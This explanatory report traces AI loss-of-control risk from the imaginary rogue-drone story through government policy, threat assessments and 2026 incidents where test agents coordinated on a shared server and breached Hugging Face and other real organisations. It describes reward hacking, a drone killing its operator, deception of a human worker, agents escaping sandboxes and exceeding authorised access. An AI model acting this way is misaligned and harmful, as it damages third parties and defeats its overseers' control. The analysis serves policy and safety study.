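The thought experiment still shows why goal specification is difficult. In an example with invented figures, the drone finds ten missile sites, earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and may attack any site unless the operator forbids it. The operator forbids four attacks. After the drone kills the operator, the trainers add a 50-point penalty for doing so.

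| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, before the penalty exists | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, after the penalty exists | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the penalty, killing the operator earns less reward than obeying, but destroying the tower earns more than either. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone could fly out of radio range. They have to think of every way to avoid an order, because the drone can use any they miss.

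Changing the default so that the drone may fire only after the operator approves helps more, because killing the operator then earns it nothing. But the drone still has a reason to get approval by any means, such as presenting a doubtful target as a certain one. The trainers could instead award 10 points for every site the operator forbids, so that the drone loses nothing by obeying. It might then report sites that don't exist so that the operator will forbid them.

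The War Zone noticed a gap in Hamilton's version. If the drone needed a human decision before any lethal strike, it could have fired on the operator only if it could rewrite its own restrictions or nobody had enforced them. The War Zone also asked why the trainers relied on points when they could have blocked attacks on friendly forces outright or installed a separate switch to disable the weapons. These are sensible remedies and would probably stop this drone, but they depend on it being unable to interfere with them.

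The story also requires an unusual simulator. A system that learns by trial and error can't discover that killing the operator raises its score unless someone has put an operator in the simulation and made it possible to kill them.

Real systems had already exploited badly chosen goals in less dramatic ways. Brookings describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game but went in circles collecting points and never finished the course. In another case, researchers asked GPT-4 to get past a test designed to keep out machines. It hired a human worker and claimed to have a vision impairment. These cases support the part of the drone story in which a system pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, but neither system attacked its overseers or resisted correction.

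The retraction nevertheless helped sceptics a good deal. For about a day, there seemed to be a first known case of a military AI turning on its operator, and then it turned out that a senior officer had passed on an imaginary one. Anyone who had grown more worried because of the test should have returned to their earlier opinion, but the retraction gave nobody a reason to be less worried than before the conference. Wiener had made the same argument in 1960 without claiming that any machine had turned on its operator.

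### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. That morning, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

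Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. It cited the same quotation from Reed, but Reed had not made that claim.

The quotation is fairly good evidence that the film made an impression. Reed was in the room and spoke on the record within months, whereas much of the story about Reagan and *WarGames* depends on memories more than thirty years old. But his remark reads like a joke, and he begins it by allowing that Biden was already concerned.

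The dates also make it less likely that the film had a large influence. Reed was working on AI strategy by the spring, when he invited three experts to the White House, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco in June, and the film did not open until July. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings, including two Cabinet meetings and two with Biden's science advisers. They also report that he was alarmed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. As a result, he gave priority to labelling AI-generated material.

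The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Loss of control appears later, in the definition of certain powerful models whose developers had to report their safety tests. One of the dangers listed in that definition is the ability to evade human control through deception. The Entity also uses deception to evade control, but AI researchers had been discussing the problem for years. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

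### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. The government had already published three papers. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes one as a discussion paper on AI's capabilities and risks, including loss of control, and another as drawing on intelligence assessments. GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts for a paper on future risks.

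The UK Government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) treated loss of control more carefully than most earlier official documents had. It reported that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic, while others doubted that anyone would ever build sufficiently capable systems. For the result to be catastrophic, the paper said, AI systems would have to gain or be given some control over something important, such as military or financial systems. It concluded that this was still a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", according to extracts in *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*.

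The paper based partly on intelligence covered only the period to 2025. Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023) reproduces some of its main judgements, which rank digital dangers such as cyber-attacks, fraud and impersonation highest for both likelihood and impact. The two papers are compatible, because an analyst who looks two years ahead will mostly find criminals and foreign governments using existing tools, and little sign of danger from future systems.

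At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It refers to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and expressed most concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records a separate discussion of loss of control.

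The 2023 Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction or estimate any probability, which is partly why China and the United States could both accept it. By signing it, governments still put on record that they considered a loss of control over AI possible and serious. Six years earlier, the advisory group JASON had told the Pentagon that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed".

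### The report for the State Department

In November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, the US State Department commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI from Gladstone AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone was a four-person firm founded the year before. It released the report, *Defense in Depth*, to the public on 11 March 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state on the first page that their views do not reflect those of the department or the government, though press reports often made the report sound like an official finding.

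Over thirteen months the authors spoke to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading laboratories. They concluded that advanced AI posed two kinds of catastrophic risk, weaponisation and loss of control. They defined loss of control as a failure in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". They believed competition made both risks worse by pushing laboratories to spend on capability and neglect safety and security.

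They proposed five groups of measures:

1. Interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain and an observatory to follow developments.
2. Preparation within government, including training, contingency plans and a list of warning indicators.
3. Public money for safety research and standards.
4. A regulatory agency that would license AI development, with civil and criminal liability for harm.
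5. International law, with an agency to check that countries comply.

Harris and colleagues compared the strictness of possible rules using an "AI breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best in the world. Their example aimed to keep anyone at least 18 months away from training a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. A longer breakout time gives officials more warning, but not if somebody steals the finished model, so the plan also depends on better security at the laboratories.

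The warning indicators, a method the 9/11 Commission had also recommended, were probably the most useful proposal for an intelligence agency.

The report's plan was much more detailed than its evidence for the danger. Interviews with 200 people can show what they fear and where they see gaps in security, but not how likely a loss of control is, and staff at AI safety organisations are more worried than most. The executive summary opens with a claim about catastrophic risks, citing the firm's earlier survey, a mathematical paper on why machines might seek power, a tweet about malware and a chief executive's testimony to the Senate. The report called the timescale and degree of risk "highly uncertain" and warned that some of its recommendations might be flawed.

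### The objections in the security press

Later in 2024, the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading published *Unfounded Fears*, a commentary attacking the Gladstone report. It begins with Skynet and ends by telling Sarah and John Connor, the heroes of *The Terminator*, to stand down. The Cipher Brief's *HAL-9000 (and AI) Shouldn't Keep You Up at Night* is a gentler opinion piece whose author thinks HAL's rebellion has coloured how people see AI.

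Both writers suspected that fiction was behind the fear, but neither showed that it was. The Gladstone summary mentions extinction only in a footnote, as the upper end of the range of catastrophes, and it mentions no films. The Cipher Brief's contributor described HAL as a machine that "became sentient and turned against its creators", and considered it more realistic that people would misuse a powerful tool. This comparison leaves out machines that do harm without being conscious or malicious, such as Hamilton's imaginary drone.

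Dark Reading's contributor was more persuasive in complaining of an "extreme lack of evidence" and in pointing out that survey opinions are not scientific analysis. In 2024 nobody could cite an AI that had escaped its operators and done serious damage. The best reply is that the Gladstone report was about future systems, which can't have an accident record yet, and that laboratory systems had already shown some of the behaviour it warned about. That reply justifies research, testing and warning indicators, but it is a much less convincing reason for criminal penalties or strict licensing.

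The commentary also criticised a proposed limit on computing power. Time had reported that Gladstone suggested Congress ban training models above a certain level of computing power, perhaps just above that of GPT-4. Dark Reading's contributor called any such limit arbitrary, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model unsafe. That is true, and the limit would have had a real drawback, since companies have now trained much larger models without a catastrophe. Harris and colleagues could answer that they wanted regulators to revise the threshold, and that breakout times gave them a reason to set one without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

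Other critics complained that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from attacks already happening. The Cipher Brief's contributor named disinformation and AI-powered fraud, and Schneier had made a similar point. Brookings likewise argued in 2025 that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems, because, it said, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its systems could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

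Officials have limited time, and a cybersecurity team dealing with ransomware this week can't put it off to think about superintelligence. But work on the two problems overlaps. Keeping thieves out of a laboratory also makes it harder for a model to get out, and monitoring AI agents on a network helps whether a criminal or the agent itself causes the harm. The Center for AI Safety anticipated the complaint in its press release, calling it "crucial" to address existing harms as well. In the news-headline experiments described earlier, reading about catastrophe also did not make people forget present dangers.

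The most serious objection concerns America's rivals. According to the Cipher Brief piece, they "are not waiting patiently" for the country to settle its ethical debates, and caution must not become paralysis. Dark Reading's contributor thought new American rules would more or less guarantee defeat in an AI arms race, since other countries could build dangerous systems anyway. The contributor added that the AI that can help make a biological weapon is also the best defence against one.

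That last point has some force when the threat is human attackers, but less when it is loss of control. A defender would need an AI that stays under control to stop one that hasn't, and two systems trained in similar ways may share the same fault. Winning the race also wouldn't protect a winner that can't control what it has built. The Gladstone plan began with export controls meant to hold rivals back and ended with international agreements, so it was not a proposal to slow down unilaterally.

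Still, the plan might have slowed American companies without slowing anybody else. As an invented example, stricter rules might cut the chance of losing control of an American system from 5% to 2%, but raise the chance that a hostile state takes the lead from 20% to 30%. If those are the only effects, the rules are worth having only if losing control would be more than about three times as bad as losing the race. Whether someone accepts that trade therefore depends on whether they expect a loss of control to cause extinction or just an expensive nuisance. The rules look worse if the hostile state is also more careless, because its lead would then bring a further risk of losing control. Neither the Gladstone summary nor its two critics estimated any of these numbers.

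## Loss of control enters official threat assessments, 2025 to mid-2026

Through the end of 2024, most public warnings about rogue AI came from scientists, AI companies and outside contractors. Governments had acknowledged the risk in the Bletchley declaration, but their security services had said little about it in public. On 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, raised it in his annual threat update, a speech usually expected to cover espionage and terrorism.

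Most of the speech was about espionage and terrorism. Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, in which McCallum reported that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. MI5 was also investigating 35% more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier. He turned to AI near the end, starting with its misuse by adversaries. Would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda and reconnaissance, and foreign states were using it to manipulate elections. MI5 itself used AI to find the one picture in a large collection that showed a gun.

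He then discussed, in about 130 words, "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", which he called "potential future risks". He gave no date or example and used none of British analysts' terms for expressing probability. He explained why MI5 should think about the subject but reported no findings.

McCallum said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The press was less careful. Insurance Journal (2025) introduced his remarks with a paragraph about *The Terminator*. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had "begun work" on rogue AI. That is a fair reading of his closing "We're on the case", but in the rest of the passage he said only that people would expect MI5, the signals agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about it.

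### Harm without intent

McCallum's most important remark for threat assessment was that AI might never "mean" to harm anyone but could still do so. Analysts can rule out a well-armed ally as a threat because it has no intent to attack. But if AI can do harm without intent, evidence that a system has no hostile feelings, or no feelings at all, isn't enough to rule it out.

The change also affects how investigators work. Earlier in the speech, McCallum described six Bulgarians who had spied for Russia, mostly for money and thrills. The people who hired them had the hostile intent, and he promised to keep "following the trails back to those giving the orders". Following the trail back from a rogue AI might lead only to engineers who had wanted to build a useful product.

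British law allows MI5 to take on such a case. The Security Service Act 1989 gives it the job of protecting national security, and lists espionage, terrorism, sabotage and actions "intended to overthrow" parliamentary democracy as examples of threats. A threat without intent would be an odd addition to that list, but the general duty is wide enough to include it.

A definition of threat that ignored intent altogether, however, would include far too much. A faulty software update can ground aircraft without anyone intending it, and nobody expects MI5 to deal with that. McCallum's phrase "evade human oversight and control" excludes the update, because the update does nothing to stop engineers from removing it. Evasion therefore partly replaces intent as a way to distinguish ordinary breakdowns from opponents that adapt to what the defenders do.

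### The House of Lords debate

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on McCallum's warning. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had requested the debate. He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for help with his speech. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international agreement to prohibit it. McCallum had mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. Fairfax also recommended *Ex Machina* as a film about machines that stop people from switching them off.

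Other speakers were more worried about passive loss of control. Baroness Kidron argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems with nobody responsible for them and nobody able to intervene in time, not because it "suddenly becomes clever". Her example was the Ministry of Defence's new £240 million contract with the American company Palantir for help with operational decisions. Baroness Bennett doubted much of the talk about AGI. She pointed to a recent power cut that affected 45,000 households in Berlin, and asked what would happen to public services that had come to rely on AI.

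Baroness Harding made the most practical suggestion, which was to follow the example of the 14-day limit on research with human embryos. A committee under Mary Warnock proposed that limit in the early 1980s, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, and it lasted 40 years. It is a good precedent for making a rule before anyone can break it, but it is harder to copy than it looks, because AGI is much harder to define than a number of days. Viscount Camrose complained in the same debate that governments, companies and researchers didn't even agree on what AGI was.

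Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He reported that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and that its alignment project would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He acknowledged that some experts expected AGI by 2030. He agreed to none of Fairfax's three requests and said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

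Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave the developers of general-purpose models a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at what level to regulate. In a later answer to Kidron, he said he personally thought a single AI bill would struggle to cover everything.

Clement-Jones had found the weakness in the government's answer. Regulation at the point of use would not cover a model that escaped while its developer was still training or testing it, because the model would have no users yet and no sector regulator would be responsible. Such regulation makes sense for a tool that reads hospital scans, because a health regulator knows what the tool is for. During training and testing, Britain relied on the AI Security Institute, which sees models before release because the companies let it.

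On 26 January, a peer quoted McCallum in a question about superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief. Three days later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium (the text is in Parallel Parliament, 2026). He too had prepared the debate with ControlAI's support.

In June a peer told the House that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and that the company had released a model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay such launches. Another peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The minister did not offer the institute any new power and repeated that sector regulators were "best placed" to handle the risks, according to Westminster Brief. The concern in this case was misuse, but a government would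 need much the same power to stop a model that its developer couldn't control.

### Preparing for an emergency

RAND Europe published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) on 30 July 2025, eleven weeks before McCallum's speech. The British government paid for the study, according to the House of Lords Library. The study defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition leaves out intent, as McCallum did.

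An invented incident shows the problem they were trying to fix. Late on a Friday, an engineer at an AI company notices that one of its agents has rented servers outside the company with a password nobody gave it.

The engineer must first decide whether this is loss of control or an ordinary bug. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model and run it where nobody is watching. The researchers recommended agreed criteria for detection, better standard tests and more information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Such tracking might reveal the rented servers even if the engineer missed them.

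The engineer must then decide whom to call. The companies' safety frameworks differed on this, and none gave a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues wanted developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also wanted governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect whistleblowers.

A threshold is hard to set because false alarms would be common. If a company runs its agents a million times a day and its monitoring software wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, staff will have 100 false alarms to check every day. They can't telephone a minister about each one. But delay is also expensive. If the agent in the example could copy itself and the number of copies doubled every hour, a ten-hour wait would turn one copy into 1,024. (These figures are invented too.)

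Containment is the least developed part of the plan. Somani and colleagues considered firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers prepare fast, flexible measures in advance, that researchers seek better ones, and that governments help protect model weights and algorithmic techniques. They acknowledged that containing a serious incident would require technical advances that nobody had yet made.

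Officials can use the plan without first agreeing how likely the danger is, which makes it more practical than most writing on rogue AI. Its weakness is that the government depends on the developer for the first report, and a company about to launch a product has a strong incentive to call the incident a bug. Compulsory reporting would help only if the law specified clearly what companies had to report, and that would require the definition that is still missing.

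Governments have since begun to rehearse for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND has also simulated a US National Security Council meeting about an AI that controls robots, drones, and water and power systems.

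### What the official documents include

Government documents from this period differ a good deal in how they treat loss of control.

| Document | Main view of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK guide to the National Risk Register, July 2026 | A chronic risk that makes other risks worse | Not among the most significant risks |
| UK science department's AI risk register | A source of many kinds of risk | Includes scenarios |
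| US Annual Threat Assessment, March 2025 | A technology that rivals want to exploit | No separate treatment |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | An advantage to seize quickly | Ranks imperfect alignment below slowness as a risk |
| China's AI safety framework, September 2025 | A technology to develop and govern | Makes its prevention a principle |

The British risk register of July 2026 covers 95 risks and scenarios. The new ones include a failure of digital systems, based on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two kinds of damage to data infrastructure. The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics and snow but not loss of control of AI. AI has its own chapter in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, next to chapters on digital platforms and the dominance of large technology companies.

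When the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, he added that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament). The AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that in a worst case unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A peer read the passage out in the Lords, according to Westminster Brief.

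The choice of document matters because businesses and local emergency planners work from the national register. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI make acute events worse, so a plan could list loss of control as one possible cause of a power cut. The UK government argues in its guide that preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, helps whatever the cause. But such a plan would not cover how to stop an AI agent that was still active on the grid.

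The American documents are mainly about rivals. The US intelligence community organized its March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment by adversary, covering criminals and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI appears chiefly as a tool these countries, above all China, want to use. That structure has no natural place for a danger without an adversary, such as loss of control of AI. The public version can't show what the agencies think in private, so the omission is better evidence of how they classify threats than of what they believe about this one.

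The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is more direct. It instructs the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The other documents avoid such a clear ranking, and this one has some merit. Every existing model is imperfectly aligned, so a department that waited for perfect alignment would never deploy anything. If the flaw is a tendency to write poor summaries, and the enemy already uses AI to find targets, then speed probably matters more than fixing the flaw.

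The ranking is much less convincing for a system that resists correction, because faster deployment would put it in more places before anyone discovered the fault. The strategy should have distinguished tolerable flaws from disqualifying ones. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 partly does this by requiring national security systems to be steerable and controllable, although officials still have to work out how to test for that.

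American lawmakers have been more willing to use the term "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, and a federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, among the legal frameworks that deal with it. The federal bill's definition is very broad and, according to one summary, covers any system that acts contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. RAND's definition would exclude this case because it requires potentially catastrophic consequences.

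China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The first version, issued a year earlier, had already warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people, a scenario rather close to the plot that McCallum disowned.

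That month the committee also issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and describes a growing consensus there on preparing for such incidents. Chinese AI rules also cover political content, so a plan for an AI emergency may not concern rogue AI. The framework is guidance, and weak evidence of what China's army or intelligence services think.

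In this small sample, the bodies that include loss of control are mostly responsible for technology or technical standards, with MI5 the exception. Those that leave it out or play it down deal with enemies or national emergencies.

### A scholar's dissent

Five weeks after McCallum's speech, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published an essay by Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech. Lindsay thought AGI was a poor guide for security policy and put the chance that it would appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He compared predictions of AGI to religious prophecies about the end of the world.

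Lindsay first argues that AI companies and defence contractors profit from predictions of both paradise and apocalypse. He cited a forecast that investment in American data centres would reach $3 trillion by 2029. Researchers call it "securitisation" when interested parties inflate a danger to win attention and funds. Lindsay thinks this happened earlier in cybersecurity, when talk of catastrophic cyber war distracted people from everyday espionage. His argument is a good reason to check a company's claims with somebody who isn't selling anything, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. It also applies poorly to McCallum, who played the danger down and announced no new programme.

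Lindsay also accused writers on AGI of contradicting themselves. In the book by Kissinger, Schmidt and their co-authors, he found AI bringing both order and instability, and leaders unable to trust their intelligence while machines kill with great certainty. Since anything follows logically from a contradiction, he concluded that such stories can support any prediction. But these pairs are not strict contradictions. For example, a missile can hit exactly where it is aimed even if the general who fired it has been deceived about what is there. The passages are vague and overwritten, but that is a less serious flaw.

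Lindsay's deepest objection comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that war depends on judgement, which depends on values and commitments that machines don't have. Computers can help with observing and acting, but people must still decide what matters. He would rather officials worried about overconfidence in automation, wars that AI fails to win, officers who forget how to think, and a financial crash when the investment doesn't pay off.

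McCallum and Lindsay both allow that a machine may not care about anything. Lindsay infers that it can't replace human judgement, and McCallum that it could do harm anyway. These conclusions are compatible, because a system could lack judgement in Lindsay's sense and still be good at breaking into computers and avoiding shutdown. It would not have to be AGI, which Lindsay defines as a single system that exceeds people in all areas, because an escape requires only certain skills. Several of the dangers Lindsay lists, such as overreliance on automated systems, are close to passive loss of control.

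Lindsay's confidence is a separate problem for planners. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90% chance that he is right, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2041 if he is wrong. The planner should then put the overall chance at 5%, which is not approximately zero. If control of such a system would fail disastrously one time in ten, the chance of disaster is 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that a planner can find Lindsay very persuasive and still have reason to monitor the risk.

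The best answer to him came in February 2026 from people who were not replying to him. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed that analysts stop arguing about distant machines and monitor the behaviour of present ones. They borrowed the intelligence agencies' method of warning indicators, and distinguished an indicator, a behaviour that would in theory signal danger, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has happened. The authors chose seven indicators:

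- scheming, or pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from the intended behaviour

The indications then determine a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour occurs only in research. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across different deployments raise it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. People can use the scale without believing in AGI or deciding whether a computer cares about anything.

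The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that employs the authors, reports that all seven behaviours have occurred across experiments, academic research and real deployments. It also admits that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true, because the indicators are broad. The game-playing program that ignored the coin, for example, was competently pursuing the wrong goal, but it threatened nobody. Level 4 includes any single case that combines three indicators, but it is unclear whether one such case is enough by itself to reach that level. If it is, a sales chatbot that drifts from its instructions, lies to customers and targets vulnerable ones could put the world at Level 4, one step from the top of the scale.

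In February 2026, there was no earlier case of loss of control to help analysts choose warning indicators. Analysts who watch for an invasion, by contrast, can study earlier invasions and discard indicators that also appeared before ordinary military exercises. The institute argued that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make the risk a national priority, but its scale measures how often certain behaviours occur, and nobody yet knows how to turn that frequency into a probability of the worst outcome.

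## AI agents break into real systems, and security officials respond, July–December 2026

Analysts got their first real cases between 21 July and early August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each announced that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had targeted real organisations. The tests measured how well the agents could attack computers, so the agents had the skill and a reason to look for weaknesses.

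### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In the test, each agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report of 26 August. The agents worked in sealed environments, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact each other.

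But they could all reach one internal server, which supplied them with software. The trouble began there in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity.

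A month later, agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders of its incident response did not yet realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

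The agents had a new message board by the following evening. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the board and report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 90% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

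On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers, took control of parts of the company's computing systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also misused an account at a second company and a cloud server that belonged to somebody else. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

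Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that something was wrong in its own research systems, where agents had also gained extensive access. Its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

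### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. The agents had reached the open internet from test environments provided by an outside partner. All three models wrongly assumed they were still attacking simulated targets.

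In the same week, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. The institute contained the incident within about an hour, then found that its agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations (AISI, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the technical paper under the words "It happened again". According to the paper, the attempts failed and did no known harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

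These cases supply some of the figures that the analyst in the earlier worked example lacked, but the estimate would change almost 2,000-fold depending on whether the analyst used Anthropic's rate or AISI's. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. However, AISI included failed attempts in its count and had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the two rates measure different things.

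The Hugging Face attack also undermines the worked example's assumption that each run is independent. Of 533 agents already active on the board on 11 July, more than 90% joined the attack, most of them within hours of the first success. One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so a low average rate of misbehaviour could still produce a very large incident.

### Two readings of the same events

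Many journalists interpreted the incidents as cases of rogue AI. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) linked the incidents to long-standing warnings about increasingly capable systems. On this reading, the agents knew their limits and ignored them, much as the warnings had predicted.

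The other reading is that people set up the tests badly and the agents pursued high scores, as tests reward them for doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The second reading fits Anthropic's cases well, because those agents thought their targets were simulated. It partly fits AISI's. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had switched off some safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". But AISI also found "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours",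 as quoted in Scientific American, and missing instructions would not explain deception.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case, with good evidence on both sides. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent must use can't produce the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time were also more likely to join. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary and comes from a company that sells those products, and a hundredfold cut is less reassuring for products that run far more often than tests do.

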